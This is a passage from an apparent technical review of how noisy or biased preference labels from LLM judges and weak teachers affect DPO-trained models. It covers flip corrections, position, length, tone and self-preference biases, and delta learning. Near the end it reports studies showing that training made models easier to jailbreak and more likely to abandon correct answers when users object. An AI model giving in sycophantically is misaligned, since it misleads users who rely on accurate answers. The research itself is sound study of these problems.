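| Method | Dialogue: 0%, 20%, 40% added flips | Summaries: 0%, 20%, 40% added flips |
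|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 85.4, 80.4, 69.8 | 72.2, 64.6, 56.1 |
| Conservative DPO | 85.3, 80.2, 70.9 | 69.6, 61.0, 57.0 |
| Ray Chowdhury's correction | 88.0, 89.3, 84.4 | 85.9, 83.5, 77.3 |
| Unbiased DPO | 90.8, 90.4, 85.6 | 86.3, 85.3, 77.2 |

When an added 20% of the preference labels were flipped, unbiased DPO beat plain DPO by 10 points on dialogue and 21 on summaries. It already led by 14 points on summaries with no added flips, so either the original labels were very noisy or the new loss also helps for other reasons. It beat the 2024 correction by a small margin on this model and by a larger one on a smaller Qwen model.

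Plain DPO lost 5 points on dialogue when 20% of the labels were flipped. That is a much smaller loss than the most often quoted figure, from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), which found that a 10% increase in noise can lower win rate by 30%. The damage evidently depends heavily on the task and on how researchers measure it.

Another claimed advantage of unbiased DPO is that developers need only an upper limit on the flip rate. The proof assumes that every pair has one certainly correct answer, which makes the ideal margin unlimited anyway. Many value judgments are less certain than even a pair with $p = 0.95$. For that pair, assuming a flip rate of 0.25 when the true rate is 0.2 again pushes the margin up without limit.

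### Finding the wrong labels

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) tries to work out which labels are wrong by training a small network to assign each pair a weight. Qu, Li and Yuan have no clean labels to train the network on, so they translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and adjust the network so that the model being trained on the pairs ranks the two responses the same way under either wording.

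With Llama-2-7B on the summaries, this method beat plain DPO in 61% to 62% of comparisons at flip rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. On HH-RLHF dialogue, it won 65% of comparisons at a flip rate of 20% and 74% at 30%. At a flip rate of 40%, it won 41% of comparisons and lost about 17%, with the rest tied. Conservative DPO lost to plain DPO more often than it won in all these settings.

Dialogue with 40% flips was the hardest setting because the network learned nearly the same weights for correct and flipped pairs, averaging 0.52 and 0.50. On summaries with 20% flips, the averages were 0.72 for correct pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones.

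*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) goes further and reverses labels that look wrong. After a period of ordinary DPO, it compares each pair's margin with the recent average. It takes a high margin as a sign that the label is correct, a very low margin as a sign that it is flipped, and a margin near the average as a sign of a tie. It then mixes three updates accordingly: one reinforces the label, one reverses it, and one discourages a large margin in either direction.

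They trained a Qwen2.5-1.5B student on labels with 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% flipped, and compared it with plain DPO trained on the unflipped labels. On the 80 prompts of the Vicuna test, the student won 67%, 66%, 71% and 62% of comparisons, respectively. It also won 67% when neither model's labels had added flips, so a large part of this advantage has little to do with repairing noise. The same student lost to plain DPO on two of the seven tests in the main comparison, including HH-RLHF.

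A student that corrects its own labels may confirm its own mistakes. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this risk and limit it by delaying the corrections and scaling them by confidence. When 20% of the labels were flipped, the method rated a flipped pair as more suspicious than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. When only 5% were flipped, it still put about 27% of its total weight on reversing labels. Some of those reversals may repair errors in the original data, but others probably reverse correct labels. This is a particular danger in value training, which may aim to teach something the student does not already favour. If only a few pairs teach an unusual principle, their correct labels will look like errors.

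### Close calls are wrong more often

All these experiments flipped labels uniformly, which simplifies the mathematics but is unrealistic. Few labellers would mistake the guide to shoplifting for the better answer, but many would hesitate over two honest replies that differ in tact. Im and Li also analyse a more realistic model, in which the labeller picks the better response with probability $\sigma(d/\omega)$, where $d$ is the true difference in reward and $\omega$ measures the labeller's uncertainty. With $\omega = 2$, the labeller picks the worse response 19% of the time when $d$ is 2.94 and 45% of the time when $d$ is 0.41. Their results for random flips also hold for this model, with small adjustments.

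Factors other than closeness also cause labelling errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimates a flip rate for each pair from the length of its responses, how improbable the text is under the student, and the student's margin. A pair with an estimated rate of 0.5 has no effect on training, and a higher rate can reverse the update.

A correction based on a single average error rate can therefore be badly wrong. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped overall, with 5% flipped among clear pairs ($p = 0.95$) and 45% among close ones ($p = 0.6$). Ray Chowdhury's correction with $e = 0.2$ would overcorrect the clear pairs, pushing their margins up without limit, and undercorrect the close pairs, giving them a target margin of only 0.07 instead of 0.41.

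### What a margin filter removes

Labels on close calls are noisier, so many developers drop those pairs, as the LLM-jp-4 recipe does with its two-point threshold for helpfulness. This removes many wrong labels with little effort and keeps the student from learning a preference where none exists. When Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of their training pairs with pairs of equal score, their method's advantage over plain DPO grew from 8 points to 18.5, apparently because plain DPO kept learning from the arbitrary labels.

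But a small margin has at least two possible causes. The responses may be equally good in every respect, in which case the student learns nothing from the pair. Or two values may conflict, with each response better on one of them, so that the overall scores are close. In the parking-ticket example, where one response was safer and the other friendlier, the winner led by half a point. A two-point filter would discard that pair, along with most others in which the constitution's principles conflict. The student would then train mostly on cases where the principles agree, and would have to extrapolate to the cases where users most need guidance.

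Filtering by the student's own margin drops pairs that the student ranks firmly against the label. This removes flipped labels, but also correct ones that the student has yet to learn. Dropping a flipped pair also loses usable data, because the pair still contains a good response and a bad one. In a comparison by Cho and colleagues, reducing the weight of uncertain pairs gave an average win rate of 53% against plain DPO, and also reversing or neutralising suspect labels raised it to 59%.

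Close pairs can be kept in the data by judging each one several times and taking a majority vote. If each judgment has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, three votes cut the error rate to 10% and five cut it to 6%. For a close pair with a 45% error rate, three votes cut it only to 42.5%, and reaching 20% takes about 70. By Lambert's prices, that many AI judgments could cost nearly as much as one human label. Voting also reduces only errors that vary from one judgment to the next, so it would not correct a judge that always prefers the longer response.

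## What does a judge's systematic bias do to the trained model?

Random errors in a judge's preference labels usually weaken what the trained model learns without reversing it. If the errors consistently favor the same kind of response, they can train the model to prefer worse responses, and more labels from that judge only reinforce that preference.

### A bonus in the reward

Suppose the judge scores each response by its true reward $r$ plus a bonus $b$ for some feature $f$ that should not count, such as length. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it prefers response 1 with probability

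$$p = \sigma\big([r_1 - r_2] + b\,[f_1 - f_2]\big)$$

An unbiased judge with the reward $r + bf$ would produce exactly the same labels, so DPO cannot tell the two parts apart. The best policy under these labels is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,(r + bf)/\beta}$$

Suppose response A is better than response B by 0.5 in log-odds, so an unbiased judge would choose A 62% of the time. B is longer, and the judge adds 0.8 for length. B now leads by 0.3, so the judge chooses it 57% of the time. Collecting more labels doesn't change that rate, and taking a majority vote, which reduces random errors, makes this error more likely. The majority favours B about 69% of the time with 11 labels, 93% with 101, and almost always with 1,001.

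A preference of 57 to 43 in the labels can become a much stronger preference in the student. If the reference model is equally likely to write A and B, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy under the true reward writes A about 148 times as often as B, while the best policy under the biased labels writes B 20 times as often as A. Real training usually stops well before this point, but it moves in that direction.

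### Position

Many judges favour whichever response comes first, or whichever comes second. A student writes one response at a time and cannot learn to "come second", so position bias does a different kind of damage. If the developer shuffles the order, A and B each get the bonus half the time, which turns the bias into noise. With a large position bonus of 3, A wins 97% of the time in the favoured place and 8% in the other, or 52% overall. The bias remains if the developer always puts one kind of response in the same place, such as the revision after the original.

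*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of chat responses, showing each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the first response at a rate 0.2 percentage points away from 50%, while Qwen 3 8B's rate was 19 points away. Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge in the study, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for agreeing with itself when asked again, so a developer who checked only for repeatability would have picked one of the worst judges available.

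The newest large models have less position bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) measured how many more verdicts changed when the responses swapped places than when the same prompt was sent twice. The difference was 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 for five language models from 2026. The paper also tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. All eight had a position bias, of up to 24 verdicts in 100. These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, which makes them tempting for labelling large datasets.

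Position bias also depends on the task. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only 4 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on chat responses. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that the same model's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs of summaries. It picked the summary shown second both times in 794 of those pairs, and the one shown first both times in only one. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the bias is generally worse in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and much smaller when a model reasons at length before answering.

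The standard remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders. If the judge gives probabilities, averaging the two log-odds cancels the bonus exactly in the model above, since $(0.5 + b)$ and $(0.5 - b)$ average to 0.5. If it gives only verdicts and the two disagree, a program can only record a tie, which can discard a lot of data. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four older open model families changed their verdict when the order was swapped on 55% of pairs, and Gemma 2 on 79%. A judge that ignored the order and guessed at random would do so on only half. Turning these pairs into ties removes the position effect, but also any real preference the judge had. Scoring responses one at a time, as in the LLM-jp-4 recipe, avoids the problem because there is no order.

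### Length and tone

Judges from 2023 were known for rewarding long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no such bias in their 21 judges, where the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded 0.011. They caution that they used only one judging prompt.

Other tests suggest length bias has reversed. Lukassen and colleagues took pairs in which one answer was clearer than the other and padded one of the two. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding. All five 2026 language models penalized it and often rejected the better answer as a result, despite instructions to ignore length. Some of this may be sound judgment, since padding makes an answer worse. But if a judge also marks down useful explanation, a model trained on its preferences will learn to leave explanation out.

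Reward models can be biased toward either concise or verbose answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether open reward models preferred correct answers to school mathematics problems over incorrect ones. A Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI did so 81% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56% when it was verbose. After a correction for length, the figures were 82% and 76%. A model based on the older DeBERTa network had the opposite bias, scoring 50% when the correct answer was concise and 84% when it was verbose. The same correction brought both figures to about 46%. Most of this model's apparent skill came from its bias toward long answers, and correcting for length cannot add an ability to judge correctness that a model lacks.

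Length filters also leave much of the length bias in the data. The LLM-jp-4 filter still allows the chosen response to be 40% longer in every pair. A developer can check for this by comparing the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses, and can then balance the data so that the longer response wins about half the time. However, balancing also removes any legitimate link between length and quality.

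Tone is harder to handle. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language models were also biased by tone. The rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not account for the whole drop. Tone bias matters for value data because tone and values often go together. A frank answer about a serious illness will probably sound sadder than an evasive one, so a judge that penalises sadness would also penalise honesty.

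A judge's bias can also affect the student without changing which response wins. For several cues, including tone and position, the typical decision model kept the same verdict but shifted its probability by more than 10 percentage points on about a fifth of prompts. A student trained on soft labels learns from those shifts, and a developer who checks only the verdicts will miss them.

### Text that a judge finds familiar

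In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models favoured their own news summaries, and that this preference was correlated with the ability to recognise them. Self-preference is hard to measure fairly because a strong model's answers may be better, and a judge that answered a question wrongly itself may be unable to tell which answer is right, whoever wrote it.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by looking at cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one. They replaced that answer with an equally bad one from another model and asked the judge again. A judge that favours itself should vote for its own bad answer more often than for the other model's. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

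The rest may matter more as judges improve. Roytburg and colleagues found no excess on open-ended requests for Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, but an excess of 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion.

Judges also favor text from related models. Awuni and colleagues had each of four model families judge responses from all four, with no model judging its own text. A family's responses won more often under a judge from the same family than under the other three judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. This advantage remained after controlling for quality, including with human labels. Familiarity seems to explain much of it. Judges assigned text from their own family about twice the probability per token, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

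Predictability may not fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own code over code they found similarly predictable, although on health questions the remaining effect was tiny. On the other hand, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text, which removed most stylistic clues. Self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told who had made each selection, but returned when the researchers labelled a selection as the judge's own, even if the label was false.

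Hiding the author's name is therefore sensible, but it does little to reduce bias when the judge can read the text. In a test on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the name removed only about 8% of the bias.

How much a judge's preference for related models affects the student depends on where the pairs come from. If the student wrote both responses, any bonus for their author applies equally to both and cancels. The bonus does not cancel in a pool of responses from many models, so the student learns to write like models related to the judge. Even among the student's own responses, a judge that prefers familiar text will favour the ones closest to its own style.

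The same bias can then hide the damage during testing. *Preference Leakage* (2025) shows that judges favour student models trained on data from the judge itself, from its parent or descendant, or from another model in its family. A developer can reduce both problems by using unrelated models to write the training data, label it and test the trained model. A mixed panel of judges also helps, but in Awuni and colleagues' data, changing the mix of model families altered 18.5% of outcomes relative to a balanced panel.

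### When the verdict is wrong but the information is there

These biases can be strong enough to make a judge less accurate than random guessing. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is worse. The judges agreed with the human labels 48.3% of the time. Asking about each pair in both orders lowered agreement to 45.6%, because position bias had been partly masking the length bias. Always picking the shorter answer would have matched the labels 79.9% of the time.

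Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained a small classifier (a probe) on the judges' internal activations, without changing the judges. The probe agreed with the human labels 84.6% of the time. Because length alone predicts those labels so well on this benchmark, they also trained a probe after removing the influence of length and eight other surface features. That probe still reached 68.6%, against 50.7% for one trained on shuffled labels. The judges' activations therefore contained information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect.

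Mukherjee and Sitaram found that better labels produced a better student model. They labelled the same pairs in three ways and used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter student on each set. On 80 test pairs, the student ranked 46% correctly after training on the judge's verdicts, 79% with the probe's labels and 83% with human labels.

However, the probe needs human labels, and its advantage is largest where surface features are most misleading. On RewardBench 2, where they are less misleading, the student gained less than 3 points. On HH-RLHF, whose helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons are the closest to value data, the probe agreed with human labels 55.5% of the time and the judges 55.1%. Either the judges' activations contain little information about those preferences that a probe can recover, or they contain more and the human labels are too inconsistent to reveal it.

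### Values inherited from a base model

A judge can also be biased toward certain values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, all built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 variations of questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. They then compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with "agency" (individual achievement and freedom) and "communion" (relationships with others).

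Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models. In one pair of models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Gemma version gave its top score to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to "Freedom". The pattern reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing, as we would expect if the pattern reflects values and not just a tendency to score certain words higher regardless of the question.

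The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave these words, even before any post-training. Christian and colleagues compared instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models in 21 combinations, and in every one "Freedom" was more characteristic of Llama than "Love" was. The gap generally grew with model size.

To see whether preference data could remove the difference, they trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed only during roughly the first third of training and never closed. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference, and a gap between Qwen and the other two families still remained. Two reward models from other researchers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs,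 though their training method was designed to preserve more of the base model.

These are large numbers for value data, considering that Liu and colleagues collected only 4,000 pairs per value.

One-word answers are a narrow test, and a reward model differs from a judge that reads a constitution. A constitution could override a leaning inherited from the base model, but it may also leave some of it in place, as happened with Gemma's preference for sycophancy in Gaebler and colleagues' experiments. A developer who picks a base model for a judge is therefore also picking its values, probably without having compared them with those of other models.

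Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that a judge's traits can pass to a student model through the labels alone. Reading the data therefore may not reveal the judge's bias.

### Correcting AI labels with human ones

Swapping positions or balancing lengths requires the developer to know what the bias is. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the bias's effect from a small set of pairs labelled by both people and the judge. Simply adding those human labels to a much larger AI-labelled set would dilute the bias without removing it.

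Let $\ell(z)$ be the DPO loss on a pair with label $z$. There are $N$ pairs with only an AI label, $\hat z$, and $n$ pairs that also have a human label, $z$. Their method, debiased DPO, minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI set}} \ell(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human set}} w_i\,\big[\ell(\hat z_i) - \ell(z_i)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the AI labels. The second subtracts the change in loss from replacing human labels with the judge's. In the example at the start of this section, the judge picks A 43% of the time. On the human-labelled set, people pick A 62% of the time, so the judge is 19 points too low. The correction doesn't require knowing that length caused the bias. It adds the 19 points back to get 62%, which moves the student's ideal margin from 0.3 in favour of B to 0.5 in favour of A.

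The weight $w_i$ corrects for differences between the two sets of responses. If the responses in the human-labelled pairs came from other models, the method gives more weight to pairs that resemble those in the AI set. Each weight is the product of two ratios, one for each response in the pair, that compare how likely the two sources are to produce that response. When both sets come from the same source, every weight is 1.

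The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The prompts in both sets come from the same distribution.
- The human labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and represent the preferences the developer wants.
- The human-labelled set covers the kinds of response found in the AI set, so that no weight has to be enormous.

An accurate judge helps but is not required. The error from having few human labels depends on $\nu/n$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree and $n$ is the number of human labels. Halving the disagreement rate therefore has the same effect on this error as doubling the number of human labels.

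Xia and colleagues tested the method by building a known bias into each judge. The judge of film reviews favoured the first response in close cases, the judge of summaries favoured length, and the judge of dialogue favoured text to which it assigned a high probability. The judges agreed with the trusted labels on only 63% to 67% of pairs. Trusted labels made up 20% of the data. The table gives win rates in percent, against the starting model for film reviews and against responses from the dataset for the other two tasks.

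| Task and built-in bias | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on trusted labels only, for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, position | 83.1 | 86.8 | 89.9 |
| Summaries, length | 71.8 | 74.6 | 81.6 |
| Dialogue, familiar text | 57.0 | 59.7 | 64.5 |

The correction closed 55% of the gap to fully trusted labels on film reviews, 29% on summaries and 35% on dialogue. The gain on dialogue is not much larger than the margin of error of 1.9 points on each figure. When 5% of the labels were trusted, the method still gained 2.4 points on summaries according to Claude Haiku 5.5, but only 0.4 according to a GPT-6 model that played no part in the labelling.

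Claude Haiku 5.5, rather than people, supplied the trusted labels for the summaries and the dialogue. It also evaluated the results in the table, so those two rows show that the method can move a student from one model's preferences towards another's. The main comparison also leaves out an obvious alternative, training on the trusted fifth alone. That might do nearly as well when a judge disagrees with the trusted labels on a third of pairs.

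Correcting a bias about values would be harder. The human-labelled set can only reveal a bias that affects the pairs in it, and Bhatia and colleagues found that the two responses in each pair in popular datasets mostly take the same stance. A developer could use a few thousand such pairs to measure a judge's preference for longer responses fairly precisely, but would learn almost nothing about whether it favours freedom over love. To learn that, the developer would have to choose pairs in which those values conflict and decide whose labels to trust when people disagree.

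## Can a weaker labeller improve a stronger student?

Most of the labellers described so far were at least as capable as the models they helped to train. A developer may use a weaker one because it is cheaper, its licence is more permissive, or no stronger model exists. Safety researchers care most about the last case, since people will be the weaker labellers if models surpass them.

A weak model can help in two ways, which are often confused. It can judge responses, though some of its labels will be wrong even when the responses are good. It can also write the responses while another rule decides which one is chosen. Most labels can then be right even if the writing is mediocre. Using weak models to write responses has produced the more impressive results so far, though mainly on skills rather than values.

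### Weak judges

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI started this line of research with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). In their experiments, a small model stands in for human supervisors and a large one for a future model that surpasses them. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe the set-up, which most later studies follow:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
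2. Have the supervisor label new examples, and fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the ceiling.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far a student trained on a weak supervisor's labels closes the gap between that supervisor and a ceiling model, which is the same student model trained on correct labels. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0%, and one that matches the ceiling model scores 100%. When Lang and colleagues had GPT-2 supervise a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, the supervisor was right 64.7% of the time, the student 77.9% and the ceiling model 93.4%. The student therefore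 closed 13.2 points of a 28.7-point gap, a PGR of 46%. The usual explanation is that the large model already has the relevant abilities from pretraining, so even flawed labels can be enough to train it to use them.

Burns and colleagues got much worse results with preference labels than with ordinary classification tasks. Stronger reward models trained on a weaker model's preferences typically recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap.

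Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a student to write responses, whereas a reward model only ranks them. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, and a 7-billion-parameter student learned from the labels with DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, the weak model had a win rate of 59.8%, the student 61.5%, and a student trained on the original labels 67.0%. The student trained on weak labels outperformed the weak model, but closed less than a quarter of the gap between that model and the student trained on the original labels.

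### Weak writers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a student can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if both are worse than its own. They call this difference the delta.

In one experiment, researchers removed from the UltraFeedback dataset every response by a model at least about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining pairs. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, as expected from imitating weaker models. DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

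A second experiment replaced quality with something easy to count, the number of bold headings in a response. The student, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote 5.9 headings on average before training.

| Training | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

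SFT moved the student towards the number of headings in the examples. DPO taught it that more headings are better, and it turned nearly every word into a heading, even though no response in the training pairs had more than three.

In a third experiment, the student, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was trained to prefer its own responses to those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The chosen responses could not be better than what the student already wrote, yet its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. Both changes are small but in the predicted directions.

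### Matching a much more expensive recipe

The main test used Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had published their preference data. They had collected responses from models with as many as 72 billion parameters and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had one small model write every chosen response and an even smaller model from the same family write every rejected one, so they needed no judge. The student was the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model before preference training, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks.

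| Source of the pairs | Chosen writer's own average | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | much stronger models | 63.0 |

The best small pair slightly outperformed the original data. Labelling by size was also fairly accurate, since GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels. A student trained with GPT-4o's own labels instead scored 62.9.

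However, the writer in the best pair was about as strong as the student on average and much stronger on the MATH benchmark, where it scored 63.1 against the student's 31.2. The student's 11.4-point gain on MATH is therefore poor evidence that a weaker model can improve a stronger one. The first two rows are better evidence. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 11.4 points below the student on average and still helped it improve by 2.1 points.

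To find out how large the delta needs to be, Geng and colleagues trained the student on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored each model's responses from 1 to 5. The student's performance rose with the difference in score up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen response also stopped mattering much once it reached the student's level. DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model worked better than SFT on responses from the 72-billion-parameter one.

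Two pairings made the student worse than it was before training. Both combined responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with responses from another strong model, with 32 or 14 billion parameters. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell during training, as in the experiments by Razin and colleagues. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both responses are much better than the student's own, lowering their probability suppresses good behaviour.

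*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a related failure. The models' developers used stronger models to write the responses in their older preference data, but this brought no improvement, probably because all the responses were too good to differ much. They then combined pairs judged by GPT-4.1 with pairs in which the larger model's response was labelled as better, as in delta learning, and found that the two kinds improved different abilities. However, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model that wrote their chosen responses is far larger than the 7-billion-parameter student, so they adopted delta learning's size-based labels but not its use of a weak model to write the chosen responses.

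### Why the student can overtake both writers

When one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, there is a simple formula for what DPO learns. Let $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ be the probabilities that the chosen and rejected writers give to a response. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, point out that the reward that best explains the labels is $\log\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$. Putting this into the formula for DPO's best policy gives

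$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the student's starting probabilities by a ratio, so the chosen writer needs to be better than the rejected writer but not necessarily better than the student.

Suppose that on hard questions the student admits uncertainty 70% of the time, the model that wrote the chosen responses 40%, and the model that wrote the rejected responses 20%. With $\beta = 1$, admitting uncertainty gets a weight of $0.7 \times 0.4/0.2 = 1.4$, and bluffing gets $0.3 \times 0.6/0.8 = 0.225$. After training, the student admits uncertainty $1.4/(1.4 + 0.225) \approx 86\%$ of the time, more than twice as often as the model that wrote the chosen responses. SFT on the chosen responses would have lowered the student's rate towards 40%.

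At $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is raised to the tenth power, and the best policy would admit uncertainty almost always. Real training stops before that point, but the formula shows why the number of headings kept growing. The ratio doesn't indicate how much is enough, so pairs meant to make a student slightly more cautious could make it far too cautious.

### When the teachers' errors outweigh the difference

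The ratio also reflects every mistake that the chosen writer makes more often than the rejected one. Geng and colleagues prove a theorem about when the useful part of the ratio outweighs these mistakes, but it applies to a much simpler kind of model that sorts inputs into two classes.

In this setting, each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and so is the correct rule. A model's strength is its cosine with the correct rule, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a guesser. The student has strength $\alpha_0$, the better teacher $\alpha_c$ and the worse one $\alpha_r$. Training pushes the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The student improves at first if

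$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0 \,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle$$

Here $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the error parts of the three models, which are what remains of each model's direction after removing the part that agrees with the correct rule. The left side is the useful signal. The inner product on the right, the overlap, measures how much the update reinforces errors the student already makes.

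For example, a student could have a strength of 0.8 and its teachers strengths of 0.5 and 0.3. These are cosines and correspond to accuracies of about 80%, 67% and 60%. The useful signal is $0.2 \times (1 - 0.64) = 0.072$, so the student improves if the overlap is below $0.072/0.8 = 0.09$.

If the teachers' errors point in random directions, the overlap is nearly always smaller than that. Its typical size in this example is $0.77/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, or 0.017 when $d$ is 2,000. Geng and colleagues conclude from this that most pairs of teachers that differ in strength will improve the student.

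Language models' errors are probably correlated, since the models learn from much of the same web text. If the better teacher's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the student's and the worse teacher's have none, the overlap is 0.156 and the student gets worse. If both teachers' errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the student's, the overlap is about −0.016 and the shared errors do no harm. Shared pretraining is therefore dangerous mainly when the better teacher shares more of the student's errors than the worse teacher does.

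The condition also gets stricter as the student improves. If the two teachers stay the same and the worse one shares none of the student's errors, a student with a strength of 0.8 can tolerate a correlation of up to 0.17 between its errors and the better teacher's, but a student with a strength of 0.95 can tolerate only 0.08. The theorem guarantees an improvement only if training stops before the teachers' errors build up, and it uses a simpler loss than DPO's, so these numbers should not be applied directly to language models.

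### Larger models can have worse values

Labelling by size assumes that the larger model is better. This is usually true of skills, but Geng and colleagues' safety tests show that it can be false for values. Before preference training, the student averaged 90.1 on three tests of jailbreak resistance. The table gives the average on these tests for the writers and for the student after training.

| Source of the pairs | Chosen writer | Rejected writer | Student after DPO |
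|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | – | 79.1 |

The pair of models that improved the student's skills most also weakened its resistance to jailbreaks most. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the writer of the chosen responses being easier to jailbreak than the writer of the rejected ones. That cannot fully explain the result, because the student also became easier to jailbreak with the Llama pair, whose chosen writer was the harder one to jailbreak. They suspect that the Tülu 3 prompts seldom bring out useful differences in safety. On three tests of whether the student refuses plainly unsafe requests, its average stayed at about 96 with all four datasets.

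Blank and colleagues found a clearer case in Olmo 3. They asked models factual questions, had the user object to the correct answer, and counted how often each model gave in. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. The rate was 35% after training on only the size-labelled pairs, and 0.6% when their labels were reversed. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, which wrote the chosen responses, gave in 22.5 times as often as the 0.6-billion-parameter model that wrote the rejected ones.

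They then trained 15 students on pairs from different combinations of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. This is roughly what the formula for the best policy predicts.

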